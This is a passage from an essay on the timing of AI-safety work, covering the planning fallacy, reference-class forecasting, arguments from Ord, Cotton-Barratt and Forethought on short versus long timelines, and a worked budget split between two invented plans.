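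Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had named this the planning fallacy. When people predict their own work, they picture how it will go and forget how similar work went before. Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud and found that they talked mostly about future scenarios. Students who had to connect their past experience to the current prediction were no longer too optimistic. People predicting when someone else would finish guessed too late. A campaign's timetable should therefore come at least partly from somebody outside the campaign.

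If the steps of both invented plans ran about 64 percent late, as the theses did, the broad plan would score 7 percent and the other 21 percent with D at 4. With D at 15, both would score 27 percent, so the broad plan would lose its advantage at the later deadline. Safety plans differ from theses, and one that needs a million firms to cooperate could run even later.

The usual remedy is reference-class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg (2006) describes in three steps in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. The forecaster first finds a group of similar finished projects, large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. The forecaster then works out how those projects' results were distributed, and finally places the new project in that distribution without trying to predict the specific events that might delay it.

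Kahneman once worked with a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members' estimates of the time they needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken from the same point, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but the curriculum was hardly used.

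The reference class in this story gave a good estimate of the duration and showed that the project might never finish. But even a large group of past projects doesn't correct forecasts by itself. Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost 45 percent more than forecast on average and carried 51 percent fewer passengers, and that cost forecasts hadn't improved in 70 years. Honest optimism explains part of this, but planners competing for money also exaggerate on purpose, and a better method won't stop them unless funders insist on it. In 2004 the British government began using reference-class forecasts when appraising large transportation projects.

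The method is weakest for projects without precedents, and nobody has prepared a society for superintelligence before. But most of the individual steps, such as passing a law, changing a default or getting small firms to replace equipment, have precedents. The history of HTTPS suggests that six years is optimistic for the broad plan. One year looks optimistic for the developer plan too, since California took almost two years from its first bill, which was vetoed, to get rules for frontier developers into force.

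### When is it too early to start?

Even a plan with a good score might do better if it started later. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* describes people as nearsighted about time, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will look like or what would help. Somebody who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that the problem lay elsewhere, or that others would have solved it anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

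But some kinds of work are worth more if they come early:

- Changing course helps more when people have traveled less far in the wrong direction.
- Gaining skills or political influence pays off for longer.
- Work that attracts other workers can multiply. Ord suggests that an early hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours later.
- Some jobs consist of stages that can't overlap, like the floors of a skyscraper, which Ord calls serial depth.

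Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples suggested starting only a couple of years early. Serial depth matters more for broad-adoption plans than for research. Additional researchers can work in parallel, but a law has to pass before anyone can enforce it, and a tool has to exist before people can form a habit of using it.

Ord was writing when surveyed experts gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040 or 2050, and the argument for growth depends on having that much time. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At 20 percent a year, a movement grows almost a hundredfold in 25 years, but only about doubles in four.

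In the race calculation, if the deadline is exponentially distributed with a mean of D years, a year's delay multiplies any plan's chance of success by e^(−1/D). If D is 4, waiting a year for better information is worthwhile only if the information makes the plan at least 28 percent more likely to work, for example by raising a 50 percent chance to 64 percent. If D is 15, raising a 50 percent chance to a little over 53 percent is enough.

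Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued in reply to Ord that people today have a special responsibility for early dangers. Many people will have a chance to work on AI that comes late, but only those working now can help if it comes soon. Each extra unit of work also achieves less as the total grows. Cotton-Barratt compares the value v of a little extra work on AI that arrives within 20 years (S) with the value of work on AI that arrives in the 50 years after that (L):

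v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how well today's work fits the eventual problem, and r is the total work that each problem will receive. Colleagues' median guesses for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work on the early case about three times as valuable as work on the late case. Under a second model, in which work today attracts more work later, work on the late case is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case. The guesses varied so much that using a different colleague's could reverse either result.

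Forecasts have since moved toward the early case. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, the first ratio would be more than 2 instead of 0.22. The third ratio has probably changed too, because far more people work on AI safety than in 2015. The original results are therefore less useful now than the list of things to estimate.

### The case for slow plans on an uncertain deadline

Twelve years after the first essay, Ord still thinks people give up on slow work too easily. *Broad Timelines* gives an 80 percent range of three to a hundred years for transformative AI and argues that planners should act on the whole range, since experts disagree and the evidence can't settle the matter. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives a one in five chance that transformative AI comes sooner, so the book keeps 80 percent of its value. On Kokotajlo's forecast it would keep a little over 40 percent.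 Even then, a slow project would beat an immediate one if its full value were three times as large.

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI's possible arrival. That estimate is for careers and organizations, which can be useful before they are fully developed. Half is too high for a plan that does nothing until nearly everyone takes part.

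A plan aimed at a late deadline should also depend less on current conditions. By 2035 different companies may lead the field, and Ord thinks China may have caught up in chips. A campaign built around one company's product or one president's opinions could be useless by then. General assets such as trained staff, trusted organizations and influence are safer because people can redirect them.

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues for preparing before major policies are feasible. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now, so governments couldn't have required clean energy then. Campaigners spent the following decades building organizations and relationships with politicians. When a large climate bill became possible in the United States, those organizations had well-designed policies ready. The essay compares this to training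 for a race before knowing the route.

The comparison with climate change supports preparing early, but its timescale is discouraging. The first World Climate Conference met in 1979, and the Paris Agreement came 36 years later. Avoiding each tenth of a degree of warming also helps by itself, while a half-finished plan to stop an uncontrollable system may achieve nothing. Second Thoughts concedes that AI will probably move faster than the climate did and that losing control of it could be irreversible.

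Some unfinished work might be useful because AI could complete it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research program gives future AI systems a direction to follow, so people don't have to rely entirely on the AI's own judgment about what to study. This seems right for research and software, where an AI system can take over work such as a half-written proof. It doesn't apply to norms, because an AI system can't finish persuading the public for us.

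Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It separates how likely each world is from how much difference a person could make in it. Researchers who can start immediately may do most to prevent an AI takeover in the early worlds. Funders may do more in the middle ones, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Outreach to students and support for junior politicians bring results only later, but people can't simply postpone them, because a student recruited in 2034 won't be an experienced official by 2035. Forethought calls the note rough, and its estimates depend on debatable judgments, such as how much worse the future would be if authoritarian governments had more influence.

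### Can institutions change within three years?

Skeptics of slow plans reply that large institutions can't change much in less than about three years, even with AI's help. They worry that less time than that may separate AI that could make governments much more competent from AI that could take over. In that case, a plan to improve society's judgment with AI tools would fail however good the tools were. Better judgment in most places also wouldn't help much if one reckless developer could still cause the catastrophe.

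Such a short limit would greatly reduce the invented plans' chances of success. If the deadline were exactly three years away, the broad plan would have a 7 percent chance of finishing in time and working, and the developer plan a 29 percent chance.

The three-year rule is too strict for narrow changes. California's frontier AI law took one year from its introduction, and in 2020 Americans stopped visiting shops within weeks. Institutions can pass a rule or change a default quickly when the people in charge want to. They take much longer to change how thousands of employees work, as factories did when they adopted electric motors. So the skeptics are probably right about plans to make government or the public wiser in general, but less likely to be right about plans that need a few specific decisions.

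The rule also counts only the time after powerful AI tools appear. A campaign that starts now can pass laws, train people and sign contracts in the years before that, leaving only the last steps for the gap. This is a good reason to start the slow steps first, even if nobody yet knows exactly which tools will arrive.

### Should the money go to both?

Cotton-Barratt suggests separate efforts for early and late AI, because a single strategy for both might serve neither well. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord also favors a balanced portfolio, but agrees that work aimed at early AI is more concrete and more neglected. He also gives an example of an idea that took long thought. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they had destroyed bombers, and somebody eventually suggested sawing them in half in view of the other side's spy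 planes.

The two invented plans can be used to illustrate when splitting a budget between plans is better than funding only one. Suppose that every step takes twice as long with half the money, that either plan would be enough if it worked, and that whether one works is independent of whether the other does.

| Chance that at least one plan succeeds | D = 4 years | D = 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| All the money on the broad plan | 14% | 34% |
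| All the money on the developer plan | 24% | 28% |
| Half on each | 23% | 43% |

Splitting the money loses one percentage point if the deadline is early and gains nine over the better single plan if it is late. That's an excellent trade for someone who can't say which forecast is right. It works because the plans can fail for different reasons. Splitting money between two campaigns that depend on the same senator would help much less.

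Splitting the budget would be a bad idea if half of it were too small to run either plan. A strategy that needs both plans to succeed would still be unlikely to work after a split, with only about a 2 percent chance under the early deadline and 7 percent under the late one.

A portfolio can be balanced even if each person contributing to it specializes. An engineer who can improve security at an AI company this month doesn't need to spend half the week founding a youth movement, as long as someone else is doing it. A large funder is better placed than the engineer to notice when no one is doing that work.
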